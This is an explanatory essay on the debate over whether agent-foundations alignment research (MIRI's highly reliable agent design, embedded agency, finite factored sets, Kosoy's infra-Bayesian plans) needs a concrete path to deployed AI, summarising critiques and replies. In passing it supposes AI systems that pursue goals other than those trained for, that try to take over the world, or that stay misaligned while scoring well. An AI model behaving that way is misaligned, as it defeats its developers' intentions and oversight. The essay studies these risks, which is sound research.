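# Whether AI alignment theory must show a concrete path to deployed systems

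## What critics ask of alignment theorists, and why

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what the people who build and use them intend. Most alignment researchers train, test and analyse machine-learning systems like those companies already sell. A smaller number define an idealised agent, prove theorems about how it would reason and choose, and expect the theorems to matter once AI systems become powerful enough to be dangerous. For years, critics, many of them from machine learning, have asked these theorists for what the field calls a path to impact, the steps by which a theorem about an imaginary agent will make a real system safer.

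### The research in dispute

Agent foundations is the search for a mathematical account of what agents are and how they reason, whatever they run on. It developed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, where Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares, Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski did much of the work. MIRI's older name for the programme is highly reliable agent design (HRAD), and most of the debate used that name. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* describes the goal as an agent that reasons well and behaves as intended even in situations its programmers never imagined. Textbook models of a rational agent fall short of this goal because they assume that the agent knows every consequence of its beliefs and interacts with the world only through a few fixed, well-understood channels. Neither assumption holds for a program that runs on a computer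 inside the world it is reasoning about and is much smaller than that world. The study of such agents is called embedded agency. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, list the programme's main topics, among them decision theory and logical uncertainty (how to hold reasonable beliefs about mathematical facts one has not yet worked out).

In her learning-theoretic agenda, Vanessa Kosoy also aims for a general theory of agents, but she builds it on learning theory, the part of computer science that proves how well an algorithm can do with the data it gets. With Alex Appel she developed infra-Bayesianism, in which a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions and the agent judges it by its worst case. She hopes to produce algorithms with proven guarantees.

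Prosaic alignment is work on AI built with roughly today's machine-learning methods. Paul Christiano, who named it, wanted to train systems on human judgement, with hard questions broken into pieces that people can handle. Redwood Research and the safety teams at the large AI companies also do this kind of work. MIRI and prosaic alignment researchers have mostly been on good terms. MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* linked to a post on why MIRI's researchers and Christiano, then at OpenAI, were going in different directions. A later MIRI newsletter included Soares's praise of Redwood as one of the best places to do alignment research on machine-learning systems.

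### What exactly the critics want

Someone who asks a theorist for a path to impact might want any of several things, and people in the debate often treat them as the same.

The mildest request is for an outline of how the work might reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI. Daniel Filan asks for this on AXRP, a podcast that began in December 2020, where he talks with researchers, including Garrabrant, about their papers and why they wrote them. He attaches no verdict to the question, and the format doesn't imply that a paper is worthless if a guest can offer only a sketch.

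It is harder to argue that each step in the outline is likely to hold. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who for years wrote the field's best-known newsletter, asked Demski for such an argument in 2020. As Shah understood MIRI's position, its researchers believed that people can learn a good deal more about ideal reasoning, that this knowledge will let them build AI systems they understand better, and that it will arrive in time to affect real systems. Shah agreed that there is more to learn and half agreed that the knowledge would help. He did not believe it would arrive in time, and he wanted to hear why MIRI did.

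The hardest thing for theorists to supply is a demonstration that a result is useful in an actual system. Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's funding of technical AI safety research, came closest to asking for one in 2017, but even he treated a demonstration as evidence rather than a condition. He wrote that a successful attempt was the thing most likely to raise his opinion of highly reliable agent design (HRAD).

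People also confuse two claims that a path to deployed systems might justify: that the research is worth doing, and that it deserves priority over everything else. The second needs a much better argument. Issa Rice (2020), in *Plausible cases for HRAD work, and locating the crux*, specified that he meant the stronger claim, that highly reliable agent design (HRAD) is the overwhelming priority and neglecting it is close to fatal. Victoria Krakovna, another safety researcher, defended only the modest claim. She argued that MIRI's research is useful because it rests on assumptions no other group is exploring, in a passage reproduced in *Daniel Dewey on MIRI's Highly Reliable Agent Design Work*, a forum discussion of Dewey's critique. Her argument is a reason to fund some of this research, but it gives no reason to think that the assumptions are true or that a tenth theorist is a better hire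 than a hundredth experimentalist.

One commenter on Rice's post gave a good test for which research deserves priority. The mainstream AI community will finish some research anyway before it builds human-level AI. Other work deserves priority if somebody can start on it today and it is probably part of the smallest amount of further research that would make that AI safe. Under this test, a theorist needs to show only that the solution is likely to be incomplete without the theory, not that the theory will solve alignment alone.

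### Dewey's critique

Dewey had a practical reason to ask, because Open Philanthropy was one of MIRI's funders. Its staff had spent over a hundred hours, some in conversation with MIRI, trying to write a detailed case for HRAD. They fell back on a simple argument that advanced AI will be powerful, small design mistakes could be catastrophic, and people who lack a satisfying description of how such a system should reason will make mistakes. Dewey agreed with much of this but doubted whether HRAD would supply a description anyone could use.

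Dewey saw HRAD as an attempt to write axioms that completely describe some aspect of good reasoning. He looked for cases where such axioms had helped with a real AI system and found none. The nearest relatives of HRAD are Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that weighs every computable hypothesis by its simplicity, and AIXI, an ideal agent that uses that method to plan. Both are uncomputable. Rice and Manheim quote Dewey's remark that neither seems "to have been applicable to real AI systems", and his worry that HRAD's descriptions would be "too taxing to be usefully applied to any practical AI system". An engineer would have to approximate them, and the approximation might lose the properties that made the axioms attractive. One can perhaps describe a neural network that learns to predict its next input as a rough version of Solomonoff induction, but that description may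 not help explain how the network works or how it might fail.

Dewey estimated that if HRAD matured and little other alignment research took place, HRAD would have about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI. He lowered this to about 10% after accounting for other research, especially on training AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve.

Dewey himself pointed out a weakness in the critique, which is that the lack of precedents might only mean that few people had tried. He had gathered no evidence on whether the axioms could survive approximation, and two accomplished machine-learning researchers had told him that AIXI was a useful source of inspiration. But much of his limited hope depended on the possibility that advanced AI would look unlike the machine learning of 2017. The strongest systems of 2026 are still trained neural networks, so that part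 of his estimate should have fallen.

### Shah's argument from levels

Dewey reported that he had found no path. Shah tried to say why there might not be one.

He began by observing that people build complicated things in layers. Someone who writes x + y in Python can rely on getting the sum without thinking about machine code. In C, they have to remember that a large enough sum will overflow, so C hides the details slightly less well. A search engine rests on so many layers that nobody could explain one in terms of logic gates alone. Layering works because each layer behaves so predictably that people building the next one can forget the caveats. This matters even more for groups, since explaining caveats to other people is slow and laborious.

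Shah granted that rough theories are useful too, but only for things that follow closely from them. For example, anyone who knows that bacteria evolve can work out that overusing antibiotics will breed resistance. Filan, who took part in the same discussion, gave theories of management and of liberal government as examples of rough theories that people had used to build better companies and a durable state. Shah answered that these are one level above the theory, and he thought advanced AI was further removed. As he understood MIRI's plan, theorists produce a theory, AI researchers use it to change how they do machine learning, and the changed machine learning then produces safe advanced AI.

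Rice's notes, *Something like realism about rationality*, reduce the argument to three premises:

1. It is very hard to use a relatively imprecise theory to build anything two or more levels above it.
2. Real advanced AI systems are two or more levels above mathematical theories of embedded agents.
3. Those theories will always be relatively imprecise.

If all three hold, the theories will not do much for advanced AI. Shah attached weak confidence to the whole thing.

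Suppose, for illustration, that a rough theory carries over to the next level with probability 0.7. The chance that it survives two steps is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and the chance that it survives three is about 0.34. A theory exact enough to carry over with probability 0.99 has about a 0.98 chance of surviving two steps. (Each figure is the chance that a step holds given that the earlier ones did, so the steps need not be independent.) Extra steps do lower the chance of success, but a 0.49 chance is hardly grounds for rejecting a theory, since an experimental programme with a single step at 0.5 would have about the same chance. Shah needs the stronger claim that a rough theory's second step is much less likely to hold than its first, because the people who take that step no longer know where the theory is unreliable. This seems plausible for large engineering projects, but it is less obvious for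 a small field in which the theorist and the engineer can talk to each other, or are the same person.

The argument also explains why Shah was more optimistic about conceptual work on machine-learning safety than about HRAD, although that work is no more exact. It is directly about the systems in question, so one rough step may be enough. For the same reason, he was less worried about Kosoy's plans, which concern the AI system that people will eventually build.

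Several people replied to Rice's post. David Manheim, who later turned it into a paper with him, objected to its division of theories into precise and imprecise. He argued that every abstraction loses some predictive power, however exact the theory beneath it, and that a theory is good if one can work out how much is lost. Economists do better with a model of perfectly rational agents, which they know to be false, than with a more realistic psychology, because they have some idea of how wrong the simple model is and can still calculate with it. Manheim seems to be right, and Rice's definition of a precise theory as one that can scale to two or more levels creates a further problem. It makes premise 1 true by definition, and one can't tell whether a theory is precise without first knowing whether it works.

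Computers work even though some of their transistors fail, because their designers allowed for a certain rate of failure. Filan argued that a mathematical theory with error bars can support further layers in the same way. Shah accepted the principle but doubted that theories of embedded agents would ever have error bars narrow enough to use. He pointed out that theories of why deep learning generalises mostly did not have them either.

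Demski's reply drew on computer security, where an engineer needs an argument that rests on a few very likely assumptions, rather than an accurate model of every attacker. To use invented numbers again, if three assumptions each have a probability of 0.98, the chance that all of them hold is about 0.94. Such an argument doesn't require a theory that predicts an agent's behaviour in detail. Shah answered that the assumptions have to be about the system one actually builds, and that someone reasoning from a rough theory of rationality has no basis for being 98% sure of anything about a system two levels away. Demski's reply therefore gives a good description of the kind of argument that is ultimately needed, but doesn't show how to reach it.

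### Is there a theory to find?

The issue in premise 3 had come up before. In September 2018 (the date is from Rice's notes), Richard Ngo introduced the phrase "realism about rationality" for a mindset that he thought lay behind agent foundations and that he did not share. He compared momentum, which physicists can define in an equation and prove things about, with evolutionary fitness, which biologists can't capture in a simple equation because it depends on nearly everything about an organism and its surroundings. A realist about rationality expects intelligence to turn out like momentum, while Ngo expected something more like fitness. Christiano seems to have had a similar view. Rice and Manheim cite Jessica Taylor's 2017 summary of his thinking, which includes the claim that the details of good reasoning are probably "messy".

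Demski surprised some readers by comparing rationality to fitness rather than momentum. He did not think a momentum-like theory of rationality existed or that his research needed one. Fitness is messy, but biologists are still much better off for having the theory of evolution. Shah replied that somebody who wants to know how antidepressants work should study animals on antidepressants, not fitness. They eventually agreed that a better question was whether any theory of rationality is precise enough for people to build layers on top of it. Shah guessed that none is, and he thought Demski would disagree.

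Kosoy defended a position closer to full realism. She argued that particular minds are messy, like the coastline of Africa, but that there can be a fairly simple theory of which minds are possible, just as there can be one of which coastlines are possible. Whether anyone needs the simple theory depends on the danger. An aircraft designer who fears a fuel explosion needs chemistry, and one who fears lightning needs electromagnetism. Kosoy traced the danger from AI to a very general fact about optimisation: when a system pushes hard on an imperfect measure of what people want, the measure will diverge from what they want. If the danger is that general, the knowledge needed to deal with it is equally general. This is a good argument that the theory exists and is relevant to the problem, but a weaker argument that the theory would be enough. Kosoy herself said that the messier, more applied levels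 would also be needed.

Ngo has since changed his mind and now holds a view very close to the realism he set out to criticise. This does not affect Shah's objection, because Shah can accept that a theory exists and still doubt that it can be applied to machine learning.

### Four cases for HRAD, and who denies what

By 2020 people were attacking and defending several different claims under one name. Rice and Manheim separated four.

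The incidental utility case for HRAD is that it produces something useful to AI safety, whether or not other research would be more useful. Wei Dai, for example, has said that decision theory helps people understand how an AI with a flawed decision procedure might fail. Few critics contest this "worth doing" claim. Dai himself raised the objection that does apply to it. He worried that such research could speed up AI capabilities, and gave that as a reason for stopping his own work on decision theory.

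The deconfusion case, which MIRI's researchers make most often, is that nobody can align a powerful AI while badly confused about what agents and reasoning are. The case does not depend on a final theory, though one would be welcome.

Precise specification is a more ambitious goal. It requires a theory exact enough that people could build an agent from the ground up and know how it reasons. Demski has said he expects this to be possible at some point. Prediction is more ambitious still, because it requires a theory that people could use to predict roughly what any agent will do, even an opaque neural network. Specification requires the theory to work for at least one advanced AI system, while prediction requires it to work for all of them. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who argued for prediction, though some critics seem to have assumed that MIRI did. John Wentworth, an independent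 researcher, does aim for it.

Leaving incidental utility aside, they combined the rest into a formula. HRAD deserves priority if:

- AI safety matters, and
- research on the safety of machine learning is unlikely to succeed, and
- at least one of the following is true:
  - even an imprecise theory of rationality helps to align advanced AI;
  - people can find a precise theory, and can also use it to align advanced AI;
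  - people can find a precise theory that predicts how arbitrary agents behave.

The critics deny different lines. Steven Pinker rejects the first because he thinks people clever enough to build advanced AI would be clever enough to test it. Shah denies that an imprecise theory helps and doubts that a precise one will be found. Christiano's remark about messiness counts against finding a precise theory, whereas Dewey's main complaint is that people could not use one if they had it. Kosoy, one of the theorists, thinks the prediction line is too ambitious because analysing arbitrary programs is almost always intractable. The formula also slightly overstates the case for prediction, since it omits the condition that someone could use the predictive theory, an objection Rice and Manheim mention elsewhere in the paper.

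The line about machine learning matters more to the dispute than the amount of argument over it suggests. A critic who expects prosaic alignment to succeed can reject the priority of HRAD without any opinion on momentum, fitness or levels. Dewey was partly in this position because he had hopes for training on human reasoning. So was Shah, who told AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, that he had more faith than MIRI in AI researchers fixing problems as they come up. Demski's disagreement with Shah is largely about this. Demski was also pessimistic about the theory arriving in time, but he worked on it because he was much more pessimistic about managing without it.

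A critic who thinks machine-learning safety will probably fail has a harder job, because he must rule out all three alternatives at the bottom of the formula. Most of the criticism is aimed at precise theories, which the deconfusion case does not need. The main objection to that case is Shah's claim that rough understanding does not extend far beyond what it directly describes. But he made an exception. People used to say that somebody could just unplug an AI if it misbehaved, and Shah thought it important that researchers had cleared up that confusion. He said it was about AI systems themselves, one level away from the thing that matters, and his impression was that HRAD's current problems were further off.

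## Clearer concepts as the route to safer systems

MIRI usually answers its critics by saying that they expect the wrong thing from its theorems. In MIRI's *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018) wrote that its work on embedded agency aims to clarify ideas such as "alignment" and "optimization", so that the people who eventually build powerful AI can see plainly what problem they have to solve. The work does not aim to find solutions that directly show how to build an aligned AI. MIRI calls this clarification deconfusion, which Soares described as making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense".

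### What there is to be confused about

Soares said that he was confused too, and "optimization" was one of his main examples. Evolution favours genes that get copied, so in a sense it optimised humans for having children. But humans have goals of their own, and many use birth control. If developers train a neural network hard towards some goal, they may likewise get a system that is good at achieving that goal but is pursuing a different one. Soares couldn't say precisely what would prevent this, and he suspected that the concepts he was using were part of the problem.

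He had a similar problem with the idea of reasoning about the real world. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, would not try to take over the world even on an implausibly large computer, because it reasons only about a Go board. Some dangers therefore seem to arise only once a system reasons about the world. But hunter-gatherers reasoned about the world well while believing in forests full of spirits, so doing so can't require an accurate model of the universe. Until somebody works out what it does require, it will be hard to say which AI systems can do it.

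Developers can build powerful AI without settling any of this, as Soares acknowledged. Evolution produced human brains without any model of how they work. But he argued that aiming a powerful system takes much more precision than building one. The industrial revolution fits the first point, since people greatly increased their ability to harness energy before they had a precise concept of it, as Richard Ngo told Filan in a 2022 AXRP episode, *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*. It fits the second point less well, because engineers also learned a good deal about safety from boiler explosions. Soares's argument is strongest if learning about AI from similar failures would be too dangerous.

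### Infinity, Faraday and the Moon

At the age of ten, Soares was puzzled that eight plus infinity is still infinity, since subtracting infinity from both sides seems to leave eight equal to zero. In his view, the best mathematicians of 1700 were no clearer about it. By twenty he had resolved the puzzle by learning concepts that Georg Cantor and other mathematicians had worked hard to develop. The example shows that a confusion can be real and that once someone resolves it, others can learn the solution with much less effort. It doesn't show that the confusion delayed practical work. Astronomers used calculus to predict planetary motions long before anyone had a satisfactory account of the infinite.

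Soares's second example comes from physics. Michael Faraday discovered many electrical and magnetic effects, guided by intuitions that he could pass on only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes. James Clerk Maxwell read Faraday's work and turned it into a few equations that other physicists could build on. So a researcher can be mostly right for years before anyone can state the theory. But Faraday experimented on the same electricity that engineers later used, while MIRI's theorists worked mostly with imaginary agents. Faraday's case may also be unrepresentative, because historians have less reason to remember intuitions that no one formalized.

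The best-known defence of this kind is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018), a fictional dialogue set in a world with advanced aircraft but no calculus or Newtonian mechanics. Beth works at an institute that studies how to get a rocket to the Moon. She is trying to work out how fast one would have to fire an ideal cannonball, on a perfectly round Earth with no air, for it to circle the planet forever. Alfonso, a sceptic, points out that nobody will travel to the Moon by cannon. Beth agrees, but tells him that he is drawing "much too direct of a line" from her mathematics to future rocket designs. She argues that anyone who knew how to land on the Moon would find the cannonball problem easy, so it is alarming that nobody can solve it.

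This is a good answer to the complaint that MIRI's problems are unrealistic. An easy, artificial problem can reveal a gap in people's understanding, and they can at least tell whether they have solved it. But readers of the dialogue already know that orbits are the right thing to study, while Beth doesn't and admits that solving the cannonball problem might teach her nothing important. The analogy also relies on one of the most exact theories in science, so it will not persuade someone who expects a theory of intelligence to be messy. *An extended rocket alignment analogy* adds that how rocketry maps onto alignment depends on what knowledge people still lack. Without chemistry, materials and precision engineering, better mathematics would have done little to help someone in 1400 build a rocket.

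Alfonso's best suggestion is to point the craft at the Moon and correct its course on the way. Beth worries that steering fins may stop working at high altitude, so a crew could only adjust a course that was already good. Prosaic alignment researchers similarly hope to correct AI systems as problems appear. The rocket analogy can't settle whether they can, because that depends on facts about AI.

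### The agent inside its world

MIRI's closest equivalent to Beth's cannonball is embedded agency. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains it with two characters. Alexei plays a video game through a screen and a controller, and he never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. That world may also contain copies of her, and her choice is itself a fact about it. AIXI, the ideal agent that Dewey thought had no practical use, is a good theory of Alexei, but nobody has a comparable theory of Emmy.

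Self-knowledge alone can make a simple agent choose badly. Suppose a program must take either a $5 note or a $10 note. It first searches for a proof about what it would get from each, and takes the $5 only if it can prove that the $5 is the better choice. If it proved "if I take the five I get five, and if I take the ten I get nothing", it would take the five. The statement would then be true, because the program would not take the ten, and logicians count an "if" statement as true when its first half is false. By Löb's theorem, if a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, the system can prove the statement. Given enough time to search, the program therefore finds the proof and takes the $5.

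Demski and Garrabrant do not expect a future AI to lose five dollars this way, and they wrote that in most cases they were not trying to connect their problems to particular ways an AI could fail. They compared their work to science and most other alignment research to engineering. They worried that developers would build powerful systems while still thinking in concepts that fail as soon as the agent is part of its world. They also thought the field was unlikely to fix all of these concepts in the ordinary course of improving AI. This second belief matters a great deal to the case for funding their work, but they deliberately left the argument for it to others.

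### How anyone would know

A theory that nobody intends to apply is hard to judge as a success or a failure. Soares's example of success was logical induction, a method that Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016 for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Machine-learning researchers did not use it, and Soares said they were not supposed to. He was excited because nobody could have written down any such theory a few years earlier.

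He acknowledged that anyone judging MIRI's progress had to rely mostly on abstract arguments, "supported only weakly" by demonstrations of what the new understanding let people do. In the same update, he announced that MIRI would keep most new results private unless it had a particular reason to publish them, partly because some might help people build more capable AI. Outsiders would therefore see fewer of the arguments they relied on, and he accepted that donors would find it harder to tell whether the work deserved support.

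Soares described what a useful end product might look like. In interval arithmetic, a computer carries a lower and an upper bound through each calculation instead of a single rounded number. This doesn't speed anything up, but it guarantees that the error is no larger than the user thinks. Developers might likewise adopt a theory of alignment for its safety alone. Soares also conceded that if deep learning was already close to human-level AI, most of the value of MIRI's work would have to come from applying it directly to deep-learning systems. Deep learning is much closer to human-level AI now than it was in 2018, so his own reasoning leads back to the critics' question of how the theory applies to a neural network.

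### What Garrabrant told Filan

Filan put the question to Garrabrant in a 2021 AXRP episode, *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*. Finite factored sets are Garrabrant's alternative to computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Agents are awkward to represent in Pearl's diagrams. A chess player's forecast of the game affects the move, the move affects the game, and the forecast is a kind of rough copy of the game, so the arrows may form a loop. Garrabrant wanted a theory that could represent both a thing and a rough copy of it.

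When Filan asked how this reduces the risk from AI, Garrabrant said that most of the benefit would come from being less confused about agency, and that he wavered on how useful the work was. Sometimes he felt he should do something else. At other times he worked on a more practical question and got stuck on the same things. His example was myopia, Evan Hubinger's idea of building AI that optimises only for the near future. To say what that means, Garrabrant wanted a better notion of time and of where an agent ends and its environment begins.

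Filan suggested simply building a system that cares about the next ten seconds. Garrabrant replied that nobody can look at a system and tell whether it is optimising for the next ten seconds. He then admitted that his example had been "a little off", because the difficulty he had in mind was about counterfactuals and the boundary of the agent, not time. He still thought the example worked, but the correction weakens it, since time was the part closest to his own theory. Ngo had a different doubt about myopia, which a better definition of time would not resolve. He thought that any training process that makes a system highly competent must push it towards long-term results, and he had seen no explanation of how it could do so without giving the system long-term goals.

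### Blue and grue

Garrabrant's strongest argument for finite factored sets was that they are also a theory of which concepts are good. His example uses a number, which is zero or one, and a colour, which is blue or green. One can also define "grue", a word philosophers use for artificial concepts of this kind, to mean either green with the number zero or blue with the number one. Number and grue together describe the situation as completely as number and colour do, so it is not obvious why anyone should prefer colour.

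Suppose that the number is one with probability 0.3, that the colour is blue with probability 0.8, and that the two are independent.

| Outcome | Probability | Grue? |
|---|---|---|
| Blue one | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 | Yes |
| Green one | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 | No |
| Blue zero | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 | No |
| Green zero | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 | Yes |

An outcome is grue with probability 0.8 if the number is one and 0.2 if it is zero, so grue depends on the number. It also depends on the colour, since blue outcomes are grue with probability 0.3 and green outcomes with probability 0.7. Someone who started with number and grue would notice that the two are dependent and could combine them, calling an outcome "blue" when the number is one and it is grue, or when the number is zero and it is not grue. This recovers colour. Number and colour are the only independent pair among the three concepts, which suggests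 that these two are basic and that grue is built from them.

In general, a finite factored set is a finite set of possible outcomes together with some basic questions, called factors, such that every combination of answers picks out exactly one outcome. The history of any other question is the smallest set of factors whose answers settle it. Number and colour each have only themselves in their history, while grue has both. One question counts as "before" another if its history is only part of the other's, so number and colour come before grue. In an issue of his *Alignment Newsletter*, Shah worked through an example of three bits with the same structure and noted that Pearl's methods do not work well here, because each bit is determined by the other two.

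The method fails if blue has probability 0.5. Grue then has probability 0.5 whether the number is zero or one, so it is also independent of the number, and nothing in the data favours colour over grue. Garrabrant's theory excludes such cases as coincidences, since a probability chosen at random would almost never be exactly one half. This is reasonable for a biased coin but awkward for a theory of reasoning, because people who know nothing about two possibilities often give each a probability of one half. Garrabrant recognised the problem and had begun to develop an extension to deal with it.

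### From two bits to a neural network

Researchers who look inside a neural network often start with its neurons, the small units that do its calculations. Garrabrant suggested this might be like describing the world in terms of grue. The network's real concepts might be combinations of neurons, and a theory of good concepts might help researchers find them. Filan agreed that existing methods seemed makeshift. In one type of study, researchers list the concepts they expect, then test whether single neurons or random combinations match them better.

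Filan objected that finding good concepts is a different problem from finding the ones a system uses. If a network had learned grue, a researcher who described it in terms of colour would have a tidier description but might predict its behaviour wrongly, and safety depends on the behaviour. Garrabrant answered with the suggestion about neurons and said that nobody would apply his mathematics directly. This answers the objection only if training tends to give networks good concepts, which he didn't argue. The mathematics is also far from practical use. In the discussion under *Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021), he listed an efficient program for small examples as an open problem and called the task "very intractable" by default.

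He also told Filan that he had been trying to understand time and decision-making when he stumbled on something that might identify good concepts. He took this as a reason to work abstractly, because abstract results can have uses that nobody planned. The many such cases in mathematics support doing some abstract research, but a funder can't use them to choose which abstract research to support. He also still only hoped that his own result would help identify good concepts.

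Soares's account of deconfusion suggests that a fairer test is whether clearer ideas spread from one person to another. Early results for finite factored sets were mixed. Paul Christiano restated the theory in more familiar terms. A reader, cousin_it, asked what a scientist could conclude from learning that one thing is "before" another, and pointed out that if Bob opens ten envelopes and tells Alice what is in three, Alice's knowledge comes "before" Bob's. Garrabrant began his reply by saying that he had no great answer, "which isn't a great sign", and then offered several suggestions. Another reader, habryka, wrote in a later review that after a good amount of thought he kept going back to Pearl's diagrams, which he attributed partly to his dislike of combinatorics. Garrabrant himself told Filan that he still pictured graphs.

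### Deconfusion about what?

Shah makes an exception for deconfusion that is directly about AI systems, but finite factored sets do not seem to qualify. Somebody would have to turn them into a method for finding concepts in a real network, show that the network itself uses those concepts, and use them to discover what the network is trying to do. Shah explained the theory sympathetically but observed that Garrabrant had not yet gone beyond a few examples towards the applications that motivated it.

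Ngo also wanted clearer concepts, but he expected them to come more from cognitive science and machine learning than from logic. In an exchange with Demski about realism, he complained that MIRI mostly studied intelligence at its theoretical limit. He doubted that anyone would have discovered evolution by imagining organisms that live forever or have infinitely many children, though he said Malthus's work on population might be a counterexample. He later told Filan that MIRI's approach was like designing a train by asking what happens as it nears the speed of light.

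Demski thought this had the direction of the work backwards, because researchers in agent foundations had inherited the perfect reasoner from decision theory and were trying to make it more realistic. Logical induction was a step towards reasoners with limited powers. Ngo replied that this approach would not get far if the starting point was incoherent. Demski's defence suits finite factored sets quite well, since they do not describe a perfect reasoner. But someone who studies a brain or a neural network can find out that a concept doesn't fit it, and Garrabrant had no comparable way to learn that he had chosen the wrong concepts.

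## Kosoy's three plans for getting from theorems to algorithms

Vanessa Kosoy wants her theorems to lead to an algorithm that people can run. In a 2020 comment on *Plausible cases for HRAD work, and locating the crux*, she described three ways to get there, Plans A, B and C, ranked by the strength of the guarantee they would give. She wrote that a sane civilization would not build human-level AI until Plan A was ready, but that in the real world people should use the best plan available when rival projects become too dangerous to ignore.

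### Cryptography, Q-learning and overfitting

Plan A needs a mathematical definition of alignment, a practical algorithm, and a proof that the algorithm meets the definition. In place of the proof, Kosoy would accept solid theoretical and experimental evidence, as cryptographers do. Most ciphers depend on an unproved conjecture that some mathematical problem is hard, and cryptographers trust the conjecture after many able people have tried and failed to solve the problem. Such conjectures sometimes turn out to be false, and then engineers replace the cipher. The makers of a dangerous AI system might not have the chance to replace it, so they would need better evidence than cryptographers usually accept.

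In Plan B, researchers design an algorithm that is provably aligned but too slow to use, then a practical one that resembles it. They argue informally and from experiments that the practical one is just as well aligned. Kosoy's example is Q-learning, in which a program keeps a table estimating how much reward will follow each action in each situation. After each step, it moves one entry a little towards the reward it just received plus the slightly discounted best entry for its new situation. If it keeps trying every action in every situation and shrinks its corrections at the right rate, the table provably converges to the correct values. But a table for a video game would need entries for every possible screen. Deep Q-learning instead uses a neural network, which can estimate values for screens it has never seen. Correcting one estimate now changes many others, and the proof no longer applies.

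Programmers could accept this loss because a deep Q-learning program that has learned badly gets low scores, but a misaligned AI might get high scores for a long time. Plan B therefore relies heavily on the resemblance between the two algorithms, and Dewey's worry about approximations applies to this step.

Plan C does without a provably aligned algorithm. Researchers would have rigorous models of every way an AI system could fail, and less formal arguments that a particular system avoids those failures. Kosoy compares these models to the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a set of classification rules is by the largest number of points they can label in every possible way. For example, rules that pick a cut-off on a line and label everything to its right "yes" have a VC dimension of 1, because they can give a single point either label but can never label the left of two points "yes"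 and the right one "no". More flexible rules are more likely to overfit, which means fitting accidents in the data. Kosoy argues that the concept makes reasoning about overfitting more precise even when nobody can calculate the VC dimension.

The example also shows how such reasoning can go wrong. Large neural networks are flexible enough to memorise randomly labelled data, yet they often predict well on real data, so a high VC dimension doesn't show that a network will overfit. Plan C also depends on knowing that the list of failures is complete, which is hard to establish without the definition of alignment that Plans A and B require.

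### Through deep learning or around it

Will Petillo later asked Kosoy in an interview whether her research would ever help people evaluate systems like large language models. She described three paths to impact. Researchers might develop a theory of deep learning, or at least strong conjectures about it, and combine it with her theory of agents. They could then prove claims about neural networks or argue strongly for them. Her theory might instead lead to new kinds of AI algorithm that aren't deep learning and that people understand from the start. If neither happened, researchers could reason by analogy from idealised algorithms to practical ones, and she again gave deep Q-learning as the example.

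Reasoning by analogy is Plan B. A theory of deep learning and a new kind of algorithm are two routes to Plan A, though a weak theory of deep learning might support only the looser arguments of Plan C. The interview doesn't list cataloguing failures as a separate path. The lists differ because Kosoy sorted the plans in 2020 by how much assurance they offer, while Petillo had asked how the theory would be applied to AI systems.

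The route through deep learning depends on a theory that doesn't exist. Kosoy told Petillo that a network may be able to represent exactly the right model of its data but have no feasible way to find it. Theorists have proved that this happens for some kinds of data. Networks nevertheless learn well from text, sound and images, so the real world must have some general property that makes it learnable. She suspects that this property is compositionality, meaning that the world consists of parts that one can often understand separately. In her undated funding proposal, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy wrote that a theory of compositional learning might explain deep learning or lead to competitive algorithms with strong guarantees. The same research could therefore serve either route to Plan A. Being competitive is a demanding condition, since developers with powerful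 neural networks will not switch to a much weaker system just because it comes with a proof.

A theory that could predict the behaviour of any program would make these routes unnecessary. Kosoy supports her objection to such a theory with Rice's theorem (named after Henry Gordon Rice, not Issa Rice). Under this theorem, no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. Suppose a checker could always determine whether a program will ever print "launch". Any other program could be modified to print nothing until it finishes, and then print "launch". The checker could then determine whether the original program ever finishes, but Alan Turing proved that no procedure can do that for all programs.

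The theorem still allows proofs about one particular program and checkers that sometimes answer "don't know". It also does not apply to a neural network that always stops after a fixed number of steps, although checking every possible input would still take far too long. Kosoy concluded only that a theorist needs some constraints on how the agent is designed. If so, a theory of deep learning will have to use specific facts about how people build and train networks.

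### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

Much of Kosoy's published work deals with non-realizability, an obstacle to any of these plans. A Bayesian learner starts with a list of hypotheses, each of which assigns probabilities to possible observations, and shifts its confidence towards those that predict best. Its predictions will converge on what actually happens if the truth is on the list. Non-realizability is the case where the truth isn't on the list, and the usual guarantees no longer hold. Kosoy thinks every embedded agent faces this problem, because its environment is more complicated than any hypothesis it can hold.

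In a made-up example, a learner watches a string of bits in which the even bits are always 0. The odd bits have also been 0 so far, for reasons too complicated for the learner to model. Its "pattern" hypothesis gives each even bit a 0.9 chance of being 0, which is nearly right, but gives each odd bit only a 0.1 chance. Its "coin-toss" hypothesis gives every bit a 0.5 chance. A pair of zeros then has probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 under the pattern hypothesis and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 under the coin-toss hypothesis. After ten pairs, the evidence favours coin tosses by about 27,000 to one, so the learner is practically certain that the even bits are random, even though they are always 0.

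In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis can specify the even bits and leave the odd ones open. Formally, the hypothesis is the set of all probability distributions in which the even bits are certain to be 0. The set is convex, meaning any weighted average of two members is also a member. The learner spreads its confidence over several such sets, and if the real world lies inside one of them, the learner can learn this and use it.

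The agent judges each action by its worst case in the set. Kosoy described the simplest kind of set in an AXRP interview (Filan, 2021), where the probability of an event is somewhere between 0.3 and 0.45. A bet that pays 10 if the event happens is then worth between 3 and 4.5 on average. The agent values the bet at 3, so it takes a sure payment of 4 instead.

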